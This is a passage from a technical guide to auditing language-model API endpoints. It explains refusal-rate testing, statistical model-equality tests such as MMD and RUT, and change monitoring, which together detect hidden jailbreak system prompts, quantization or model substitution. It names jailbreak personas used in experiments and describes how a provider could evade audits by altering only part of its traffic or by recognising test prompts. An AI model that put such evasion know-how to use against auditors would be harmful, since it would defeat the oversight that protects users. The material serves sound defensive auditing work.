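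Two more labels are useful, one for answers that a filter blocked, if the auditor can recognise them, and one for unusable answers, such as garbled text. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) keeps unusable answers apart from both refusals and compliance. The grader in that study saw only the prompt and the answer, so it couldn't favour a particular model. In an audit, the grader likewise shouldn't be told which side an answer came from.

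A grader's mistakes also change the measured rate in a predictable way. If *R* is the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the grader recognises and *t* the share of other answers that it labels correctly, then

measured rate = *R* × *s* + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *t*)

With *s* and *t* both at 95%, a true rate of 70% comes out as 68%. The auditor can estimate *s* and *t* by labelling a sample of answers by hand, then recover the true rate with the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

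*R* = (measured rate + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

The correction assumes that the grader makes the same errors on both sides, but a hidden prompt may change how the model words its refusals. Suppose the model refuses 90% of requests on both sides, and the grader recognises 98% of plain refusals but only 80% of those written in the voice of a persona. The measured rates will be 88% and 72%, a difference of 16 points when the true rates are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse a comparison. In its biology test, the more accurate model appeared less accurate. The auditor should therefore label a sample from each side by hand, without knowing which side each response came from.

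Graders also vary from run to run. Larsen's grader gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical answers from one model, probably in part because it ran at temperature 1. Temperature 0 should reduce this. In languages other than English, the auditor needs a native speaker to check the grades. The grader in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* agreed well with native speakers in most of the Indian languages tested but much less in Telugu, where 46 of the 68 disagreements came from four prompts.

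### How many requests

The number of requests depends on the size of the fall that the auditor wants to detect. If *p*₁ is the normal refusal rate, *p*₂ the rate after the change and *p̄* the average of the two, the number needed on each side is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test, which checks for changes in either direction, with a 5% false alarm rate. The 0.842 corresponds to a statistical power of 80%. The formula assumes independent samples.

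Suppose a hidden prompt lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 70%. The average of the two rates is 82.5%, and the two terms in the brackets are 1.053 and 0.427. Squaring their sum gives 2.19, and dividing that by 0.25² gives just over 35, so the auditor needs 36 requests per side.

If the provider gives the altered prompt to only one fifth of the traffic, the refusal rate becomes 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The drop is a fifth as large as before, and the formula divides by the square of the drop, so the auditor needs 435 requests per side.

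| Share of traffic with the altered prompt | Refusal rate | Requests per side |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 36 |
| Half | 82.5% | 100 |
| One fifth | 90% | 435 |
| One tenth | 92.5% | 1,471 |

These numbers are slightly optimistic because the formula is an approximation. A standard correction raises 36 to 43 and 435 to 474.

Auditors should be careful about borrowing sample sizes from other studies. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference, roughly that between 95% and 90%. That is enough to compare one sample with a fixed value, but two independent samples would need 393 questions each. The researchers asked both versions the same questions, which makes up for some of the shortfall, and they said the minimum was not a guarantee.

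An auditor can also send the same requests to both sides and look only at those whose grade changed, which removes the variation between easy and hard requests. If ten changed, nine of them from refusal to compliance, the p-value is 0.021.

To learn how a model treats a whole subject, an auditor should use most of the queries for different requests. Twenty answers to one question about lock-picking show how the model treats that question, but little about how it treats fraud. Repeats help to show for which particular requests the model's behaviour has changed, especially at high temperatures. For one of Larsen's models, a single answer matched the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at 1. With three answers at a temperature of 1, agreement rose to 94.8%. The models he tested had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may be steadier.

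Testing several subjects separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten subjects and a 5% limit for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Lowering the limit to 0.5% per subject brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 70% then takes 60 requests per side in each subject, or 600 per side across all ten.

### Settings and the decision rule

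Both sides should use the same temperature, length limit and reasoning effort. The auditor should test at the temperature customers normally get, such as 1, even though a temperature of 0 gives steadier answers. Requests should alternate between the two sides or go to both at once, so that a change during the test affects both.

Apps need more care. Wang and colleagues used new accounts with the same subscription, turned off memory and chat history, and opened a new browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question. They entered the same question in each app and its API, then submitted everything within seconds. To stay within the companies' limits, they sent at most 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, 435 requests take almost nine hours.

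Web search should be off if possible, because it adds another source of variation. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) found that ChatGPT and the API cited similar numbers of web pages for the same health questions, but only about 11% of the pages were the same. A clean account may not receive the version that prompted a complaint, so if the complaint came from one customer, the auditor should also test from that customer's account, with permission.

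Finally, the auditor should decide before testing what will count as a change. One reasonable rule is a fall in the refusal rate of at least 10 percentage points with a p-value below 0.05, confirmed on another day with new requests. The rule includes a minimum size because even a trivial difference has a low p-value in a large enough sample. If the trusted version refuses 34 of 36 requests and the product refuses 25, the p-value is about 0.006, but the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 8 to 42 points. The auditor can then be fairly sure that refusals fell, but not by how much. If the test finds no change, the auditor should report how likely it was to detect a real one. With 36 requests per side, the chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% is only about 12%. An auditor who repeats the test every week also needs a stricter p-value threshold, because each test adds another chance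 of a false alarm.

### What a refusal test misses

A prompt that unlocks only one subject may barely change the overall refusal rate. Suppose the set has 20 requests on each of ten subjects, and the model normally refuses 95% of the requests on each subject. If a hidden prompt removes every refusal on one subject, the overall rate falls only to 85.5%. The rate for that subject falls from 95% to zero, which is obvious when each subject is measured separately. If the set has no requests on the subject, the test will miss the change.

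The test also misses changes in opinion or persona that don't affect refusals. It wouldn't have caught the February 2025 instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. To find such changes, the auditor has to ask about people and disputed subjects and compare the content of the answers.

When a serving fault garbles text, a grader with only two labels may count the nonsense as a refusal because it gives no help, or as compliance because the model didn't decline. Larsen's models complied least often at the highest temperature he tried, and he suspects some of the answers were too incoherent to help anyone. Ordinary questions with easily checked answers, such as arithmetic, will reveal these faults better than dangerous requests will.

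### Innocent explanations

A change in refusals can be real and still have an ordinary cause. The auditor should rule out the likely ones before accusing anybody.

| Explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| Announced update | Read the release notes and any published system prompts, and compare their dates with the change |
| Staged rollout of a new version | Test from several accounts, then test again a week or two later |
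| Personalisation or memory | Repeat the test from a new account with both switched off |
| Location | Repeat the test from another country with otherwise identical settings |
| Added filter | Look for identical replacement messages, error codes or answers that stop partway |
| Updated grader | Grade the saved baseline answers again with the current grader |

Staged rollouts are the hardest to recognise. A company that tries a more permissive version on a fifth of its users can produce the same 90% refusal rate as a hidden prompt on a fifth of the traffic. A rollout is the more likely explanation if each account consistently gets either the old behaviour or the new one, and the new one gradually reaches every account. Companies make many updates without announcing them (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026), so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of anything improper.

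Studies differ in how they count answers blocked by a filter. *RefusalBench* counts them as refusals, which makes sense for measuring what users can get from a product. Li and colleagues counted blocked requests separately, and these made up 2% of their total. An auditor looking for a hidden prompt should calculate the refusal rate both ways. If a new filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, the overall refusal rate may stay high even though a hidden prompt has made the model itself compliant.

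## Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model

An auditor who can run the claimed model can compare its answers with the endpoint's on any subject, even a harmless one, without judging whether an answer is a refusal. The simplest method is to run both at a temperature of 0 and check whether the texts are identical. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They sent 100 questions to several commercial hosts, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies. Small differences in software and chips are enough to change the wording.

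The researchers also tried three other shortcuts for spotting quantized models, but none worked well enough to replace statistical tests on many answers. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When asked about themselves, models could correctly state their name and developer but not their precision, and a system prompt giving a false name usually overrode even those answers. Benchmark scores mostly differed too little to be useful.

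### The model equality problem

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem its formal statement. The auditor draws prompts from a distribution π, such as a random choice from 25 questions. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reference model answers prompt *x* with text *y*, and Q(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the endpoint, with the same sampling settings. The two hypotheses are

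H₀: π(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = π(*x*) Q(*y* | *x*) for every *x* and *y*

H₁: π(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) ≠ π(*x*) Q(*y* | *x*) for some *x* and *y*

A model equality test takes a sample of answers from the endpoint and another from the trusted copy, and either rejects or fails to reject the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. A good test has high power, meaning a high probability of detecting a real difference, with few paid calls.

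Because π appears on both sides, the test covers only the prompts the auditor might send. If π contains only ordinary questions, H₀ is true even for an endpoint that answers those normally but applies a jailbreak to dangerous ones.

Answers are hard to compare directly because so many are possible. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so 25 prompts with 50-token answers allow more than 10²⁵⁶ prompt-answer pairs. Two samples of 250 answers may have no answer in common even if the same model produced both. The tests therefore compare some simpler feature of the answers.

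### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures the distance between two distributions using a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two items are. Gao and colleagues tried several kernels for text and got the best results from a simple one based on Hamming distance. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test works as follows:

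1. Send each prompt several times to the endpoint and to the reference model.
2. Count the matching positions for every pair of answers to the same prompt.
3. Average the counts separately for pairs within the reference sample (*A*), pairs within the endpoint sample (*B*) and pairs with one answer from each (*C*).
4. Calculate MMD² = *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
5. Draw two samples from the reference model and calculate MMD² for them, and do this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these results at least as large as the real one.

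Shuffling the two sets of answers, as Leshin and colleagues do, can replace the last step when reference samples are scarce.

Suppose the reference model answers the egg question with "Boil it eight minutes" and "Boil it ten minutes", and the endpoint answers "Sure boil it eight" and "Sure boil it ten". If each word is one token, the two reference answers match at three positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. No reference answer matches an endpoint answer at any position, because "Sure" shifts the words after it by one position. MMD² is therefore 3 + 3 − 0 = 6. If the endpoint had given the same two answers as the reference, *C* would have been 3.5 and MMD² would have been −1. An estimate from a small sample can fall below zero by chance.

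The Hamming kernel misses some differences between models because the result depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If one model answers "yes, thanks" or "no, sorry" equally often, and another answers "yes, sorry" or "no, thanks" equally often, their MMD is zero. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids this for AI agents by comparing which tool the agent chooses instead of its wording. When the agent has only a few choices, its kernel can detect any difference in how often the agent makes each one, given enough samples.

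The Hamming kernel works well on many alterations. Gao and colleagues asked five models to continue short extracts from Wikipedia, sampling ten answers to each of 25 prompts at temperature 1. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words). It detected one 4-bit format at least 89% of the time on these models, but only 12% of the time on Gemma-2 9B, which they tested separately. Its power against 8-bit versions was 100% for two Llama models with 70 billion weights, 79% for Llama-3 8B and 8% for Llama-3.1 8B. An auditor can't assume that a test that works on one model will work on its successor.

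### Commercial endpoints in summer 2024

The researchers then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving one of four Llama models. They sent the requests between 4 July and 27 August 2024. They used the Wikipedia prompts for all four models and added programming and chat prompts for the two smaller ones. Since hosts commonly run models at either 32 or 16 bits, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both versions. The researchers repeated each test on ten samples with a 1% limit for false alarms, and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repeats rejected it. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

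Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two of Groq's four and one of Fireworks' four. Every endpoint at Azure, DeepInfra, Together.ai, Replicate and Anyscale passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai. The paper discloses this and states that no audited company saw the results before publication. The audit is more than two years old, so it isn't evidence about what these companies serve today.

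Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and its answers were less varied than the reference model's. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B solved 6% of the programming problems, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. Fireworks' version of the same model also failed the test on those problems but solved 68% of them, so a difference in the distribution of answers doesn't necessarily mean lower quality. Passing doesn't prove that an endpoint runs at full precision either, since Together.ai had disclosed that it used quantization.

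The default Llama 3.1 chat template in a popular software library added the current date to every prompt, but the hosts' templates evidently didn't. This mismatch could easily have skewed the audit by producing differences that had nothing to do with the weights. The researchers noticed it because the prompt token counts reported by the hosts didn't match their own, and they switched to the Llama 3 template, whose counts did match. An auditor should compare token counts before the first real test.

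### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test, or RUT, to need only one endpoint answer per prompt. Sending the same question ten times, as MMD requires, is unusual behaviour that a provider could notice. RUT does most of its work on the auditor's own machine:

1. Send each of about 100 different prompts to the endpoint once.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference model, at the same settings.
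3. Use the reference model to score every answer, including the endpoint's.
4. Work out where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt, as a number from 0 to 1.
5. Test whether these numbers are spread evenly.

The score is the average log-rank of the answer's tokens. At each position, the reference model ranks its whole vocabulary by probability, given the prompt and the answer so far, with the most likely token at rank 1. For example, if an answer has five tokens with ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 20, the natural logarithms are 0, 0, 1.10, 0 and 3.00, and their average is 0.82. An answer containing only the most likely tokens scores 0, and less likely tokens raise the score. The logarithm keeps one very rare token from dominating the average. This score separated altered models from the originals better than the four others tested, including the plain log-likelihood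 of the answer.

The next step turns the score into a randomised rank:

*r* = (number of reference answers with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score) / *m*

Here *m* is the number of reference answers, and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, which are common when answers are short and predictable. If 60 of the 100 reference answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, four score the same and *U* is 0.5, then *r* is 0.62.

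If the endpoint is serving the reference model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference answers and is equally likely to take any rank among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They bunch towards 1 if the endpoint uses words to which the reference model assigns low probability, and towards 0 if the endpoint runs at a lower temperature than the reference.

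The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the ranks are. With *n* ranks sorted from lowest to highest as *r*₁ to *rₙ*, it is

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + the sum over *i* of ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *rᵢ*)²

If the ranks were evenly spaced, the *i*-th rank would be at (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*). For five prompts, that gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the calculation for two invented endpoints.

| Even spacing | Ranks, endpoint A | Squared gap | Ranks, endpoint B | Squared gap |
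|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.2704 | 0.08 | 0.0004 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.2025 | 0.33 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.0961 | 0.47 | 0.0009 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.0400 | 0.72 | 0.0004 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.0049 | 0.91 | 0.0001 |
| Sum | | 0.6139 | | 0.0027 |
| ω², after adding 1/60 | | 0.63 | | 0.02 |

The 5% critical value is about 0.46 for large samples and slightly lower for five ranks. The test therefore rejects H₀ for endpoint A, whose statistic is 0.63, but not for endpoint B, whose statistic is 0.02. A real audit uses about 100 prompts, because five can reveal only a very large difference.

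The statistic doesn't show whether the ranks were too high or too low, so the auditor should also look at the ranks themselves. Neither RUT nor MMD can show which individual answers came from an altered model. *DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests check whether the answers are consistent with the reference model's distribution as a whole. RUT needs the reference model's token probabilities, while MMD needs only its text.

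### Detecting hidden jailbreak prompts

In the most relevant experiment, Zhu and colleagues put a jailbreak in the system prompt and asked ordinary questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They tested two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it, with three jailbreak prompts (Dan, Anti-Dan and Evil-Bot) adapted from Shen and colleagues' collection. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.5 and cut every answer off at 30 tokens.

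Each simulated audit made 100 endpoint calls. RUT used them on 100 different questions, and MMD used them on ten questions with ten answers each. A third test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS), used the same 100 questions and log-rank scores as RUT but pooled the scores instead of ranking each answer against others to the same question. The researchers varied the share of traffic that went to the jailbroken version from 0% to 100% and ran 500 simulated audits at each share to estimate the power. Power AUC is the average power across all the shares.

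| Model | Hidden prompt | RUT | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Dan | 0.895 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| Mistral-7B | Anti-Dan | 0.893 | 0.781 | 0.872 |
| Mistral-7B | Evil-Bot | 0.892 | 0.766 | 0.873 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dan | 0.888 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Anti-Dan | 0.858 | 0.816 | 0.854 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Evil-Bot | 0.893 | 0.753 | 0.871 |

If a test caught nothing until the altered share of traffic reached some threshold, and caught everything above it, its power AUC would be 1 minus that threshold. An AUC of 0.89 would then correspond to catching any prompt applied to more than about 11% of the traffic, and 0.75 to more than 25%. Real power rises gradually, so this is only a rough guide.

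All three tests did well on ordinary questions alone. RUT came first in every row, but it beat KS by only 0.004 to 0.022. For these prompts, the log-rank score and the larger number of questions probably matter more than how RUT ranks the answers.

### Quantization and sampling settings

The same tests mostly missed 8-bit quantization. At a 5% false alarm rate, a test that can't detect any difference has a power AUC of about 0.05. RUT scored 0.049 on the 8-bit versions of both Mistral and Gemma, while MMD scored 0.090 on Mistral and 0.043 on Gemma. On an 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B, RUT scored 0.132 and MMD scored 0.158. RUT's score on that model rose to 0.253 with mathematics questions instead of WildChat, but that is still far too low to rely on.

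The tests did better on 4-bit models, but were less sensitive to them than to the jailbreaks. RUT scored 0.642 for Llama, 0.586 for Mistral and 0.392 for Gemma, and MMD scored 0.625, 0.500 and 0.214 for the same models. On programming questions, RUT's score for the 4-bit Gemma dropped to 0.136. A host could therefore serve a 4-bit model to some of its customers and often pass the tests.

For an auditor concerned with refusals, failing to detect 8-bit quantization is tolerable, because it barely changed refusal rates in Kadadekar's tests. Failing to detect 4-bit quantization could be more serious, since some 4-bit models in those tests refused far less often than the originals. An auditor who suspects 4-bit quantization should measure the refusal rate directly rather than rely on the endpoint passing RUT.

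Both tests can also detect wrong sampling settings. Gao and colleagues compared three models at a temperature of 1 with the same models at 0.5 and 1.5, and MMD detected the difference at least 97% of the time. Zhu and colleagues varied the temperature and top-p, which discards the least likely tokens, on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B. They compared each combination with their default of temperature 0.5 and no top-p cutoff, using WildChat and mathematics questions. RUT had consistently higher power than MMD or KS.

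This sensitivity helps an auditor find serving faults, but it complicates the search for a jailbreak, because an honest host that ignores the requested temperature will also fail the test. An auditor can check for this by sending a few prompts repeatedly at temperatures of 0 and 1. If the answers vary equally at both, the endpoint is probably ignoring the requested temperature.

### Live endpoints and a missing space

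Zhu and colleagues also tested three small models on commercial hosts, using their own machine with an A6000 graphics card as the reference. As a control, they compared the reference with the same model running on an A100 card. The table shows how often repeated tests rejected H₀. They counted a rejection rate above 50% as a significant difference.

| Model | Where it ran | RUT | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
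| Llama-3.2-3B | A100 (control) | 9% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nebius | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Novita | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | A100 (control) | 6% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | Hugging Face | 19% | 100%, or 21% after a correction |
| Gemma-2-9B | A100 (control) | 6% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Nebius | 31% | 43% |

The 100% for Mistral on Hugging Face came mostly from a formatting difference and could have led to a false accusation. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the beginning of each answer, which the researchers' own copy included. They ran MMD on characters rather than tokens, so the missing space moved every later character one place, just as "Sure" did in the egg example. When they put the space back, the figure fell to 21%. RUT gave 19% without any correction because it scores how likely the words are instead of comparing positions. Anyone using a string-based test should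 first read some answers from each side and remove trivial formatting differences.

Gemma on Nebius is harder to judge. The researchers counted it as a match because both figures, 31% and 43%, are below 50%. But they are well above the control's 6% and 8%, so there may be a real difference too small for 100 calls to detect reliably. An auditor who got this result should send more prompts before calling the endpoint faithful.

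### When a provider alters only part of its traffic

A provider that sends a share *q* of its requests to an altered version produces a mixture:

Q(*y* | *x*) = (1 − *q*) × P(*y* | *x*) + *q* × P_altered(*y* | *x*)

If a fraction *q* of the traffic is altered, the true squared distance that MMD estimates is *q*² times what it would be if all the traffic were altered. The same applies to the unevenness that RUT measures. According to a mathematical analysis by Zhu and colleagues, when the distance is small, the number of prompts RUT needs is inversely proportional to it. If a fifth of the traffic is altered, the distance is one twenty-fifth as large, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many prompts. If a tenth is altered, the auditor needs about 100 times as many.

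Cai and colleagues saw this loss of power in a simulation with MMD. They mixed answers from two 70-billion-weight Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test's power was about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. On smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even without mixing.

The hidden prompts were easier to catch at low shares because they changed the answers much more. One twenty-fifth of a difference may still be detectable with 100 calls if the full difference is very large, but not if it is small. An auditor can therefore have some confidence in detecting a crude jailbreak on a fifth of the traffic, but very little in detecting a subtle one.

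The altered share may also depend on the request, because a provider could try to recognise tests and answer them with the genuine model. Cai and colleagues note that this can easily defeat any method that relies on known, fixed prompts. RUT is better protected because it uses varied questions that look like ordinary traffic and sends each one once, but Zhu and colleagues didn't try it against a provider who knew exactly how the test worked. Here too, the best protection is a private set of questions, ideally taken from the auditor's real use of the product.

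Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most promising remedy. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. But the provider has to agree to use it, and the certificate would cover a system prompt only if the provider included the prompt in what the chip certifies.

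### Honest hosts with different settings

The tests above assume that the auditor knows the endpoint's legitimate settings, but hosts often don't document them. For example, a host may penalize repeated words or add a harmless default system prompt, and its endpoint may then fail a test against a reference model run without that setting.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by widening the null hypothesis. It generated answers from the claimed model in 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and set the threshold high enough for an honest host to pass in any of them. The models were Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, both newer and larger than those in the earlier studies. With the wider null hypothesis, adapted versions of RUT and MMD never detected a provider that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with a closely related model.

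The researchers work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and were comparing these tests with their own method. They also tested only short answers and substitute models, not jailbreaks. Their result still shows that RUT is powerful when the auditor can rule out every innocent difference in settings, but much less so when many are possible.

Their own test uses the claimed model to measure how surprising each returned answer is. It first finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, which absorbs small shifts across all the answers, the kind an honest host's settings usually cause. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, because a substitute model produces a few very unusual ones. For short answers from Qwen, it flags the endpoint if at least eight out of 200 are this surprising.

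On 26 ordinary commercial endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of Qwen, running on the developer's own platform and giving long answers. In that case it detected none of the 10% substitutions, even with 400 requests.

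A method that tolerates harmless default prompts might also tolerate a harmful one. Mei and colleagues audited a Qwen endpoint that openly added its own system prompt, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. The test flagged a Gemma endpoint that added a prompt and used 4-bit weights in 0.4% of audits with short answers and 53% with longer ones. The test therefore often detects an added prompt, but not always, and it flagged both endpoints for something they had disclosed.

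### From "different" to "jailbroken"

The hidden-prompt results come from two models released in 2024, with 7 and 9 billion weights. The figures may not apply to a large model from 2026. A newer model might refuse to adopt the persona and answer ordinary questions almost normally. It might also mention the strange instructions, which would make them easier to detect.

The three prompts were also broad, since each gave the model a persona that probably showed within the first 30 tokens of most answers. Neither RUT nor MMD would detect a narrower prompt that left the answers to WildChat questions unchanged, however many questions the auditor sent.

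The solution is to include requests that the model should refuse. Refusals tend to be formulaic, so most of the reference answers would have low log-rank scores, and an answer that complied would probably rank above them. The published experiments don't show how well RUT works on such requests, so the auditor should first try it on the reference model with and without a known jailbreak.

RUT needs the weights, so it doesn't work on closed models. With MMD, the developer's own API can serve as the reference. *KBF* (2026) also does this, using questions at the limits of what a model knows. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 model substitutions and rejected none of the 16 honest controls. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also uses reference endpoints, and tries to estimate the share of traffic that the reseller has substituted. Both methods are mainly meant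 to detect a different model. *KBF* is designed to ignore ordinary variation in how a host runs a model, so it may also miss a hidden prompt added to the correct model.

A positive result from any of these tests means only that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, RUT detected fine-tuning on both harmful and harmless examples within the first pass through 500 training examples. It also detects a wrong temperature or a 4-bit copy. To find out whether a difference affects safety, the auditor has to measure refusal rates on both the endpoint and the reference model. If the endpoint refuses as often as the reference across all the subjects tested, a jailbreak is unlikely to have caused the difference. If it refuses much less often, a hidden prompt, harmful fine-tuning and badly done quantization are all serious possibilities.

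## Monitoring an endpoint for changes over time

An auditor without a trusted copy of a model can still compare an endpoint with its own baseline, and some of these checks are cheap enough to run every hour.

Comparing outputs to a baseline can't reveal a problem that already existed when the auditor recorded the baseline. If the recipe app's maker added a hidden jailbreak in February and the auditor recorded the baseline in March, every later check will pass while the jailbreak stays in place, and the only alarm might come when the maker removes it.

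Published monitoring methods differ mainly in whether they require the endpoint to return logprobs, accept a temperature setting or just produce text.

### Logprob tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitor an endpoint by repeatedly sending it the letter "x". They request one token of output, ignore which token comes back, and keep the logprobs of the top 5 to 20 candidates.

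These numbers vary even when nobody has changed anything. Over two weeks in August 2025, the logprobs that GPT-4.1 returned for "x" fluctuated around their averages. Temperature doesn't cause this, because the logprobs describe the model's probabilities before the software applies a temperature and picks a token. It comes from differences in batch size and hardware. An auditor who raised an alarm at every difference would never stop, so the method compares averages:

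1. Send "x" *N* times in the baseline period and *N* times later.
2. If a token appears in some replies but not in others, fill each gap with the lowest logprob in that reply, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob over the baseline (*aᵢ*) and over the later replies (*bᵢ*).
4. Calculate *S* = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *n* tokens of |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.
5. Get a p-value for *S* by shuffling, which here means splitting the pooled replies at random many times.

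Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.40 and −2.60 in the baseline and −0.52, −1.31 and −2.66 a week later. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.09 and 0.06, so *S* is about 0.057. The random splits show how much the endpoint normally varies, and therefore whether this value is large.

The prompt "x" can reveal a change made for some other purpose, even though the letter has no meaning. The reasoning is that fine-tuning or quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, and so shifts the probabilities after any prompt. In a comparison of 16 prompts, the longest, with 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than "x".

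### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which gets similar sensitivity from text alone. A border input is a prompt for which two or more possible first tokens are nearly tied for most likely.

At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can decide such a tie. If two candidate tokens have logprobs that differ by *d*, the more likely one has probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)) at temperature *T*. The table shows how this probability changes when a model change widens the gap by 0.01.

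| Temperature | Ordinary input, gap from 2.00 to 2.01 | Border input, gap from 0 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% to 88.2% | 50.0% to 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 100% to 100% | 50.0% to 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 100% to 100% | 50.0% to almost 100% |

At a temperature of 1, detecting either shift would take a huge number of answers. At 0.001, the ordinary input still gives the same token every time, but the border input goes from giving two tokens about equally often to giving one of them almost every time.

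The researchers prove a general version of this. For two candidate tokens, their formula for the signal-to-noise ratio of one answer reduces to

√(*p*(1 − *p*)) × *δ* / *T*

where *p* is the probability of one of the tokens and *δ* is the small change in the gap. Lowering *T* increases the ratio without limit if the tokens are tied, because *p* stays at one half. If one token is ahead, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T* does, and the ratio falls to zero.

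Exact ties should almost never happen, but computers round their numbers, and the natural variation described above can tip a near-tie either way. Border inputs are therefore common, and finding one doesn't require access to the model:

1. Send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of five such prompts 50 times and record how often each token comes first.
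3. At each later check, send the five prompts three times each.
4. For each prompt, calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the earlier and later shares, and average it over the five prompts.

The simplest possible test would raise an alarm whenever a token appears on one side but not the other. For *k* tied tokens, *n*₁ baseline answers and *n*₂ later ones, the chance of a false alarm on one prompt is at most

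*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂

With two tied tokens, 50 baseline answers and three later ones, a single prompt would give a false alarm in 25% of checks, because three tosses of a fair coin land the same way a quarter of the time. With five prompts, at least one would give a false alarm in 76% of checks. Averaging the distances across prompts solves most of this problem. The expected average is 0.5 when every tie has collapsed. An unchanged endpoint with perfectly tied tokens would reach that average only if each of the five prompts gave three identical answers, which has about a one in a thousand chance of happening.

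### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues built Stability Monitor to work on complete short answers. It uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so an auditor doesn't have to search for border inputs and possibly repeat that search after each change. The researchers call each 800-request snapshot a fingerprint.

The system converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each prompt, it then calculates the energy distance between the baseline answers (*X*) and the new ones (*Y*):

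energy distance = 2 × average distance from *X* to *Y* − average distance within *X* − average distance within *Y*

The energy distance works like the maximum mean discrepancy in the previous section, but uses distances instead of similarities. If the embeddings were single numbers, with baseline answers at 0 and 1 and new answers at 3 and 4, the average distance between the groups would be 3 and the distance within each group 1, so the energy distance would be 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4. Stability Monitor adds up the results for all the prompts and gets a p-value by shuffling, as logprob tracking does. It repeats this every few hours against the same baseline and adds each result to the earlier evidence. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

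The researchers tested the system on a model they hosted themselves. The system detected a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software or 8-bit quantization at the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or about 18 hours at the hourly rate used in these tests.

### Access, cost and accuracy

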